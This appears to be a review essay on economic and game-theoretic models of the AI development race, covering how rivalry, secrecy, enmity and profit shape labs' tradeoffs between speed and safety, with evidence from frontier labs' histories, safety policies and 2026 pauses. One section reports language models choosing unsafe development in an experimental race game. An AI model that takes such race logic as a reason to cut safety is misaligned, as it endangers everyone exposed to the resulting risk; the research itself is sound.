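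Decisiveness also determines whether secrecy is safer than openness. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply to win. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with an enmity of 0.9, openness is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness, *m*, is above 6. Below 6 it is safer, because luck matters a good deal and even closely matched rivals gain little from cutting safety.

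Luck also removes the danger that remained at zero enmity, when states don't mind losing to each other. The least careful state now has some chance of beating a more careful one, so it can only gain by taking more care. This holds until every state is completely safe.

It isn't obvious how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect *m* to be low while researchers are still searching for a method that works, and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Frontier models look more like the second case, since each is largely a bigger and better-trained version of the last. But the step to superintelligence may require a new method.

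Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, hurried a satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without starting a race. These cases fit the theory but hardly test it, because the researchers chose one example for each combination of a small or large gap between rivals and secret or public capabilities. South Africa's neighbours also probably couldn't have raced it even if they had known about its weapons.

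The model also allows the loser to cause the disaster. This seems realistic for AI, where every lab trains and tests powerful models before anyone has won. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, part of the benefit of being careful goes to the other side, so each state spends less on safety. With full enmity and no information about capabilities, the level of safety that states choose can fall by half.

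Information about a rival's capabilities raises the danger, but an inspector can reassure a developer about how carefully its rival behaves, so these results don't show that labs should hide from inspectors. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, according to Gan's summary, hidden capabilities also make pacing harder to sustain. But an inspector who checks a lab's safety work will usually learn how capable its models are too, so an agreement might need inspectors who report on the safety work and keep the capabilities confidential.

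### When safety research backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, adds the option to wait. Two states move through three levels of knowledge, with some chance of advancing a level in each period. At any time, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At the third level, the technology is perfectly safe. Winning has a payoff of 0, losing reduces a state's payoff by *e*, and a disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1.

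In one example, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at level two and the laggard is at level one. Suppose the most powerful version available to a state carries a 25% risk of disaster. Both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. The chance that the race ever ends in disaster is about 4%. If safety researchers cut the 25% risk to 15%, the risk is low enough that both states deploy their most powerful version immediately, and the chance of disaster rises to about 16%.

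In Stafford and colleagues' analysis, safety research reduces the danger once the technology is safe enough that both states would deploy it anyway. States with high enmity reach that point sooner because they are willing to deploy riskier technology. So research that makes powerful AI somewhat safer is most likely to increase the danger when rivals are still holding back, and most likely to reduce it when they are already reckless. It therefore matters whether AI labs are holding anything back for safety's sake. OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay suggest that they sometimes do.

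In the draft's model, the danger can also fall as a race gets closer, contrary to a common intuition. A laggard at level one can deploy only a crude version of the technology, which carries an 11% risk in another of the draft's examples. At level two, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% risk. A laggard that hates losing and has a decent chance of winning with the crude version will gamble on it, so the danger falls when it catches up. If enmity is only moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to win even by gambling, it waits, and the danger rises as it closes the gap.

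This result contradicts Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader takes the most risk when its rival is right behind it. The results differ because their teams learn nothing by waiting, whereas two evenly matched states in the later model can each hope to win later with something safer. Which model suits AI better depends largely on whether another year of work would make a superintelligence much safer to build.

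The result is a problem for a policy of keeping China slightly behind. Chip controls could leave China at the most dangerous distance, too far behind to win while being careful but close enough to win by taking more risk. A much larger lead might avoid this, as might having no lead at all. Stafford and colleagues warn against using the model to decide which country to help or hinder. They think it may be better to reduce enmity, which in their model never raises the danger and often lowers it. They examine only the safest equilibrium in each case, so actual states could do worse.

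### When more firms compete for the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Hostility between governments plays no part in the model. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

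Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though the firm that builds AGI can expect a net loss. Dziuda explains in an account from UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five firms compete for a prize worth 100, with a 60% risk of a disaster that would cost each of them 100. The winner has a 40% chance of avoiding disaster and keeping the prize, so it can expect 40 − 60, or −20. Before the race is decided, each firm has a one-in-five chance of winning and can expect 8 − 60, or −52. If one firm drops out and this lowers the risk to 58%, that firm can expect −58. Each firm therefore stays in the race, although all five would prefer to cancel it.

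This could explain why a chief executive would ask for regulation while spending billions to go faster. It requires no foreign rival, so American firms could in principle be in this position even if China had no AI industry.

The critical number of firms also affects whether governments should limit computing power. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. Below the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because firms that expect to profit from AGI spend some of the extra resources on protecting that profit, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, a cautious publicly funded project or a believable commitment to safety by one firm can help in some circumstances. The commitment works because competitors slow down when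 a rival does. Anthropic's delay would have to be long enough, and hard enough to reverse, for its competitors to believe in it.

Merging the labs has drawbacks that a model of speed and safety doesn't include. A single company with the only superintelligence would have extraordinary power over everyone else, including the government that was supposed to regulate it.

### People and language models in the race game

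All of these results assume that developers calculate well. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people play the many-round game of safe and unsafe development in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. A safe choice moved a player's company forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more at once:

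| Your choice | Opponent is safe | Opponent is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The company in front then won 100, or the two companies split it if they were level. The winner, but not the loser, risked losing everything, including earlier payments. This risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group that had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

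Players chose unsafe development 56% of the time on average over the first five rounds, according to a later analysis of the data. They chose it often even in the 90% group, where two players who were always unsafe could expect only about 7 each, compared with 59 each for two who were always safe. Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that people who took more risks in a separate test would choose unsafe development more often. The data supported neither prediction. Players were somewhat more careful at 60% and 90% than at 10%, but the researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results.

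The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. This came from an exploratory analysis, and in the regression planned beforehand the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance. There is less evidence for the title's claim about falling behind. In one version of the analysis, players who were further ahead made fewer unsafe choices after a round in which both had been safe, but in another version that link wasn't significant.

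Imitation matters for the common-rule view because it suggests that one developer's carelessness can spread to others, and that care might too. But the experiment leaves out the hazard externality, since a player's unsafe choices could wipe out only that player's own winnings. It also had no group who played alone, so it can't show how much of the recklessness came from having a rival. Unsafe development paid more in every round, so even a player without an opponent would have had a reason to choose it.

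Han, Domingos and others later gave the game to language models. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with those of the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, the rate of unsafe choices was:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
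| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano is close to the human average, but it plays differently. People mostly reacted to what their opponent had just done, whereas no single factor predicted that model's choices well. People also varied more than GPT-5-nano. Pham and colleagues sorted all the sequences into eleven common patterns and found that people used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

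Adding competitors didn't steadily raise the rate of unsafe choices in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often in last place (33% of the time) than in the lead (20%). When the prompt described the company's boss as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, with 50% in last place and 63% in the lead. The description of the boss changed the rate of unsafe choices more than the company's position in the race did.

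Language models may also not follow the game well. When Pham and colleagues tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models in the comparison may do better, but the researchers didn't give them the same test.

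Neither experiment closely resembles the situation of a real lab, whose leaders answer to investors, employees and regulators, know their competitors personally, and may spend months on a decision that a player makes in two minutes. The games are better suited to comparing rules. Researchers could run the same race with an inspector, a penalty for unsafe development, or a danger that falls on both players, and see how behaviour changes. The most useful addition would be a group that plays without an opponent.

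## How much of the speed comes from the rival

A developer may hurry because it is impatient, because other people bear most of the danger, or because it wants to beat a rival. An outsider can't easily tell these motives apart, since a lab that wants to beat Google and a lab that wants its revenue sooner will buy the same chips. Gan separates them by modeling an industry of three labs, removing one motive at a time, and recalculating how fast the labs go and how likely a catastrophe is.

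### Three labs and a month of delay

The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can do the work of a machine-learning engineer and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months, whatever the labs do.

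The danger comes partly from running powerful models and partly from training stronger ones whose properties nobody yet knows. It rises with capability and falls as safety researchers learn more. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed there. With the numbers Gan chooses, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure. If safety researchers learned nothing in the meantime, delay would only add exposure, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs.

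He takes a few of those numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes most of the others. At full speed, with half of all computing power going to capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of that risk falls in the last three months.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. Gan calls the required amount a hurdle. If a common rule moves all three labs together, delay costs them only the wait for their money. He sets that cost at 3% a year, so the month has to remove 0.25 percentage points of hazard. (Hazard adds up the monthly rates of catastrophe, and small amounts of it are nearly the same as probabilities.)

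The hurdle for a racing lab is 8.25 points, which is how much danger a month's delay must remove before it seems worthwhile to the lab. Each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds (the hazard externality), so the month has to remove three times as much danger, which raises the hurdle from 0.25 to 0.75. Delay also makes the lab less likely to win the prize for commercial leadership, which is worth half the industry's value. Each month of delay therefore lowers the lab's expected earnings by 2.5%, which is also multiplied by three and adds the other 7.5 points.

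Removing one or both of these forces gives the following results. The 37-month figure follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates, though he doesn't report it.

| What makes the labs hurry | Computing power in capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience, hazard externality and contest | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Impatience and contest | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
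| Impatience and hazard externality | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Impatience only (the common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Because computing power keeps doubling, research continues even at a share of 0.06%, which by month 69 is more computing power than a lab's entire stock at the start. The labs' computing power would have to grow almost 3,000-fold in under six years, and customers would have to pay for that growth while their models improved only slowly. A less ambitious rule, which may delay the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months, reduces the risk much less. Even the best version leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

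### The contest's share

A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest alone lowers it by 63, so the contest seems to account for 91% of that reduction. But removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and the contest then accounts for only 39% of the reduction. Neither order is the right one, because the two forces multiply each other. Asking how much each contributes is a bit like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Gan reports both orders and their average, and repeats the calculation for a less dangerous takeoff.

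| Contest's share of the gap in risk | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

So at the higher risk the contest explains more of the gap on average, and at the lower risk the hazard externality does.

The main weakness is that Gan never measures the contest. He assumes that racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research, works out what hurdle would make them do so, subtracts impatience and the hazard externality, and assigns the rest to the contest. The contest's share is therefore partly a residual, which would include a founder's wish to cure diseases and, because the model contains no foreign rival, fear of China. The model shows that three American labs could race at full speed without a Chinese competitor, but not that the contest between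 them is why they race.

The residual also depends on how dangerous the labs think AI is. If they think going at full speed carries a 10% risk, a month of delay removes only 0.63 points of hazard. That is below the hurdle of 0.75 created by impatience and the hazard externality, so the labs would put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest. The same is true for any risk below about 11.8%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, though he expects the figure for a full-speed takeoff to be higher. If a lab's leaders privately share the median view, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to explain its pace without a rival.

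Greater impatience could also explain the speed without the contest. With a discount rate of 33% a year instead of 3%, impatience and the hazard externality would together produce the full hurdle of 8.25. That rate would be extreme for an established company, but perhaps not for a start-up whose investors want a large return within a few years. A common rule would still cut the risk from 75% to 33% in this case, because it makes the labs count the whole danger. A higher discount rate therefore weakens the claim that the contest causes most of the speed more than it weakens the case for a common rule.

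Gan's equations imply that if the other two labs vanished, the remaining lab would take between 55 and 69 months, depending on whether one lab creates a third of the industry's danger or all of it. That is a large slowdown, but it relies on the low discount rate and on leaving out the revenue a lab earns from customers along the way.

This is a new working paper whose inputs describe a scenario and don't come from any real lab. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of it himself.

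### Restraint by one lab, and full openness

If one lab cuts its research to 0.06% and stays there, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A milder cut, to 10%, slows the others only to 46%.

Requiring more safety work also has a limited effect on its own. When every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, each raises its capability research to the remaining 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, not to slow the race.

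Full openness would slow the labs as much as the common rule. If every lab published each advance in capability immediately, research by one lab would move all three forward equally, so no lab could build a lead and the contest would disappear. The hazard externality would disappear too. A lab that contributes a third of the research would bring everyone's arrival forward by a third as much as before, and the shared danger would change in the same proportion, so the lab would weigh earlier arrival against danger just as the whole industry would.

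Gan presents this as an ideal case. Real labs publish late and keep some research private, and either practice brings back part of the competition. Foreign rivals can also read what American labs publish, so someone who wants to stay ahead of China would reject the proposal even if it ended the race at home.

### Firms that can respond to each other

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and keep it, so none can offer to slow down for as long as the others do. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows such offers because its two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and each can see what the other has done. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster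 that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the danger typically grows with the firm's distance from the threshold.

A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. When both race, their profits grow at α − β. When both pace themselves along the threshold, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), but nothing can go wrong. Starting from the threshold, joint racing is no better than joint pacing if

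effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth the same as it is under the danger the firms actually face.

If α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and *g* = 0.5, with time in years, profits grow by 20% a year in a race and by 10% with pacing. Racing and pacing are then equally good at a hazard of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster each year. If the firms discount the future at 30% a year, pacing is worth 1 / (0.3 − 0.1), or 5 times the current yearly profit. Racing is worth 1 / (0.3 − 0.2 + hazard) times that profit, which is 6.7 times at a hazard of 0.05, 5 at 0.10 and 4 at 0.15.

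That comparison shows which outcome the firms would prefer, but not which one they will reach. The figure of 0.10 is also the lower of two cutoffs for equilibrium. Below it, the firms cannot keep up permanent pacing, because either would gain by racing. Between 0.10 and the upper cutoff of (1 − *g*)α, which is 0.25 here, either pacing or racing can last. The upper cutoff contains α alone because a firm that slows down against a rival that will race regardless gives up its own growth without getting slower growth from the rival in return. Only above 0.25 is the danger high enough that a firm would slow down even against such a rival.

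When the hazard is between 0.10 and 0.25, the firms are in something like an assurance game played over time. At 0.15, both prefer pacing, worth 5, to racing, worth 4. They can keep pacing if each will pace for as long as the other does and race forever after a breach. They can also race forever because each expects the other to race. The firms can reach the better outcome without a government imposing it, but they need some reason to expect each other to pace. This is more hopeful than Gan's result, in which a voluntary pledge always collapses, because the firms here can respond to each other.

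Faster safety progress makes a slowdown easier to sustain. If *g* rises to 0.8, racing offers little extra growth over pacing, so the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.10, and a hazard of 0.15 now rules out permanent racing. A slowdown is also easier to sustain before AI is far ahead of safety research. If the firms are already far above the threshold, they keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing too much danger in the meantime.

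### Hidden capabilities

Labs use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival can't close, since both have the same top speed. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more tempting.

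In the example above, with a constant hazard of 0.12, pacing can last if the lag is at most about eight months. At 0.15, the limit is about 22 months. The inputs are invented, so only the pattern matters. Below a hazard of 0.10, pacing can't last even with full transparency, and above 0.25 it can last however long the lag. Between those values, an outside evaluator who works inside the labs and reports on unreleased models could shorten the lag enough for pacing to last.

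Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that public knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous when teams act only once. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use that knowledge to check whether a rival is keeping its word. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

### When a larger disaster doesn't deter

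In both of these models, a large enough danger can slow the developers down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this stops being true at the end of a race, when two players are each able to deploy AGI. The player who deploys first pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the AI is safe, which has probability π. If it isn't safe, both players lose *D*. Assuming that the second player gets no part of the prize, each compares

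deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster is the same whichever player deploys, so it cancels out, and a player deploys whenever π*V* is greater than *I*. Suppose the AI has a 60% chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, a disaster causes a loss of 200 and the prize is worth 100. Deploying first has an expected value of −30, and letting the rival deploy has one of −80. A player with no rival would deploy only if the prize were worth more than 150, but a player with a rival would deploy for any prize above about 17. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region. If the loss from a disaster is 400 instead, the upper limit rises to about 283, while the lower one stays at about 17.

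Fear of the disaster can speed up the race. If a player thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, going first cuts the expected loss by 20. That is more than the cost of deploying, so the player would go first even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this a saviour premium and attributes the reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

All of this depends on the rival deploying anyway. If neither player deploys, each gets 0, which is better than −30, but the comparison leaves that option out. The British memorandum on the Seistan railway made the same omission. Tan defends this by saying he is describing a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default and no one can influence that any longer. This may be right about a rival who can neither be seen nor stopped, but it fits the labs less well, given OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's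 delay.

Sharing the prize would also help. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the player who comes second is guaranteed about 47% of a safe AI's value, because going first is then hardly worth it. Tan also recommends making developers liable for the harm they cause. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so liability would have to deter developers beforehand.

### A developer with no rival

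A developer without rivals would still accept some risk if the benefits were large enough. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how long a society should use AI that makes it richer but could wipe it out. Under a simple rule in the working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), society should continue as long as the yearly growth from AI exceeds the yearly risk of extinction multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000 a year, so for them that value is about 6.

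If AI brings 10% yearly growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the risk offsets 6 percentage points of growth, so society should go ahead. A 2% risk offsets 12 points, so society should stop at once. Even in the first case it should stop eventually, because richer people gain less from more money and have more to lose by dying. How soon depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If money loses its value faster, at a rate economists also consider plausible, society should stop after 4.5 years, when it is 57% richer and has taken a 4% risk.

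Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up", and his results mainly show how much depends on them. The planner in his model also can't make AI safer by waiting. Impatience doesn't affect the choice in this version, because the growth and the danger arrive at the same time, but it can matter a good deal in other models. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who discounts the future may prefer rapid growth now even if extinction is certain to follow.

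Medicine is the exception to the cautious results. Extra years of life keep their value even for people too rich to gain much from more money, so a society that expects AI to lengthen lives may accept much more risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average, and supposes that a safe superintelligence would let them live for about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence now would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone was below 97%.

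The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls the acceleration he takes Bostrom to favour "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The 97% figure, however, comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and Bostrom also asks how long to wait for safety research. Suppose the danger starts at 50%, researchers remove a fifth of what remains each year, and about 2.5% of people die each year in the meantime. It would then be best to wait about seven years, until the danger had fallen to 10%. If researchers could halve the danger every year, the best wait would be four years, and the remaining danger would be about 3%. If they could remove only 1% of it a year, it would be best to launch immediately, because more people would die during the wait than the research would save. Most of the delays Bostrom calculates are also shorter than ten years.

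He adds that safety researchers will probably learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. If that is right, a lab's hurry today is weak evidence that it is racing anyone, since a lone developer might hurry too. A lab's refusal to pause once it had the system would be stronger evidence of a race.

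In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that he has left out important considerations, including the view that puts reducing existential risk first. Future generations would lose everything if humanity went extinct but very little from a delay of a few years, so a planner who counted them would usually wait longer. Even so, in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. A lab run by such people could move faster than the public would choose, even without a rival.

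## What drives the frontier labs

Gan's model can't show that competition makes the labs move fast, but the labs' history offers more direct evidence. If a lab hurries because of a rival, it should speed up when that rival appears, and its leaders should worry about the rival in private as well as in public.

### Labs founded to compete with other labs

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI lab in London, the year before. Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December, and two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". The emails came out through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and parties to a lawsuit pick the documents that help them. But neither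 man was writing for the public, and both saw Google as their rival.

Anthropic began with a similar quarrel. Its founders had worked at OpenAI, and Transformer describes them as alarmed by how fast the company was progressing. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that they "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". They responded by setting up a competing lab. Musk did much the same in 2023, when he announced xAI less than four months after signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause.

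Amodei defends the decision as a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company pushes others to copy it. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He admits that a leading company has more influence of this kind but "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race to superintelligence as well as copy its precautions, and that the precautions are still far too weak.

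In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, these labs felt considerable enmity toward each other from the start, because each group of founders trusted itself more than the existing labs. That explains why there are so many competitors better than it explains their pace today, when thousands of employees and investors also influence decisions.

### How labs reacted to new competitors

Google had built a chatbot called LaMDA before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had not opened LaMDA to the general public, partly because it feared damaging its reputation. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red". The company announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, and in April it merged its two AI labs, DeepMind and Google Brain.

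Google's technology can't have changed much in the ten weeks between ChatGPT's release and the announcement of Bard, Google's own chatbot, so competition from OpenAI probably prompted the announcement. ChatGPT also showed Google how much people wanted a chatbot, which might have hurried it even if OpenAI had then gone out of business. But Google had good reason to wait while nobody else offered one, because it earned most of its money from advertising, much of it next to search results, and a chatbot that answers questions directly threatened that income. Competition's effect on Google's research is less clear. In April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, Google had already described PaLM, a language model three times the size of OpenAI's GPT-3.

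The Chinese lab DeepSeek had a similar effect in January 2025, when its R1 model came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at a much lower price. Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would bring forward some releases. So foreign labs can speed up American ones, but DeepSeek did it by offering customers a good, cheap model, which an American lab could also have done.

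### What a few months are worth

The company with the best model changes often. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's IPO prospectus, thezvi judges that the company fell behind OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 and regained the lead with Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Google claimed first place on a ranking of coding agents for its new Gemini 4 Neon, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). None of the three companies has led the market for long, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out.

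Customers move to new models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before the filing came from models less than six months old, and its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45% when its models fell behind. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to this lag, though he also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer.

Even so, Anthropic's revenue is very large. It was running at $1.4 billion a year in March 2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), and $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, a rate of about $67 billion a year.

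Competition also pushes prices down. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5. Yeni Şafak reports that on Vercel, a platform for software developers, the share of text traffic going to open models, which anyone can download, rose from 13% in April to more than half in August. It adds that Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending there. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's head of strategic foresight, Dean Ball, said after Moonshot released an earlier Kimi model that such models could undermine the leading labs' business.

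Chinese developers matter to the American labs as low-priced competitors, whatever the Chinese government intends. Without them, American labs could charge more, but each would still lose customers to the others whenever it fell a few months behind.

### Whether profit alone would be enough

With this much money available, the labs might move just as fast without rivals. One way to judge this is to ask what a lab loses by waiting.

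Suppose a lab earns 100 a quarter from its current model, and its next model would raise that by 45%. Delaying the release by a quarter costs the lab 45 if it has no rivals. If a rival releases on time, the lab may also lose, say, half its existing revenue, which would bring the cost to 95, with just over half due to the rival. If the new model would instead raise revenue by 145%, the delay costs 145 without a rival and 195 with one, so the rival accounts for only about a quarter of the cost.

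The growth rates in this example are Anthropic's for the third and second quarters of 2026, though not all of that growth came from new models, and the loss of half the revenue is hypothetical. Still, the calculation suggests that profit alone could explain most of the hurry during a boom, and that the contest matters more as growth slows. The economist Kenneth Arrow made the related argument in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the new product partly replaces the monopolist's existing sales. Google's caution with LaMDA fits this argument well. A lab that sells only AI in a fast-growing market has less existing business to protect.

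Some of the labs' deals are hard to explain if they care only about beating rivals. Anthropic has agreed to pay Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, up to $120.5 billion for computing power through 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all of it is available. A company whose main goal was to beat Anthropic would be unlikely to rent it computing power. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models, so Google makes money even when it loses a customer to Claude. These ties should reduce hostility, but they also give Anthropic more computing power to race with.

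Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, most of it over the next seven to ten years. That was nearly 13 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026, and is still about six years at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it has competitors. So even if the labs made such commitments because they were competing for scarce chips, the pace of development could continue after the competition ends.

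Anthropic's shareholders have less power over the company's pace than shareholders at most companies. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held for the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the law requires the company to weigh shareholders' profits against a public benefit. Investors can refuse to buy more shares, but they can't easily make the founders move faster.

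The prospectus also contains some of the best evidence for the contest motive. thezvi interprets it to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Prospectuses list nearly everything that might go wrong, so one such warning is limited evidence. But about a month later, Amodei asked Congress to limit the speed of that same process, as one would expect from a lab in a coordination failure.

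### Rivals in the safety policies

The labs promise in their safety policies not to train or release certain models without adequate protections. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the October 2024 version, Anthropic might also lower its protections if another AI developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk.

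OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it promises to announce the change and to remain more protective than that developer. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. The new version does not commit Anthropic to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

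This makes some sense, because a lab that stops while a reckless competitor continues may make nobody safer. But if three labs each lower their safeguards because the other two have done so or are about to, each can truthfully say that it added little risk, even though the combined increase is large. The new condition also resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a significant lead will be uncommon.

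These clauses would still apply without Chinese competitors, because any developer can trigger them. They have probably had a modest effect on the pace of research. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026), Altman acknowledged in September 2026 that the older policies dealt with the release of finished models and neglected what happens during training.

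### The pauses of 2026

Four lab leaders endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. David Sacks then wrote that unless OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down on their own, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August, and both companies stopped or postponed something that autumn.

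| Lab and month | What stopped | For how long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement-learning training of models meant for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks; the large run until 28 August | Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, after incidents of its own |
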